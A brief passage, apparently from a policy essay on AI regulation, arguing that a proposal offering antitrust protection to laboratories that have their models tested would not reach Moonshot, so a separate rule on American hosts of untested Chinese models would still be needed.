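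The trade also covers only laboratories that want the antitrust protection, and Moonshot has no use for it. American hosts could therefore keep selling untested Chinese models, so the proposal would complement a rule on hosts but could not replace it.
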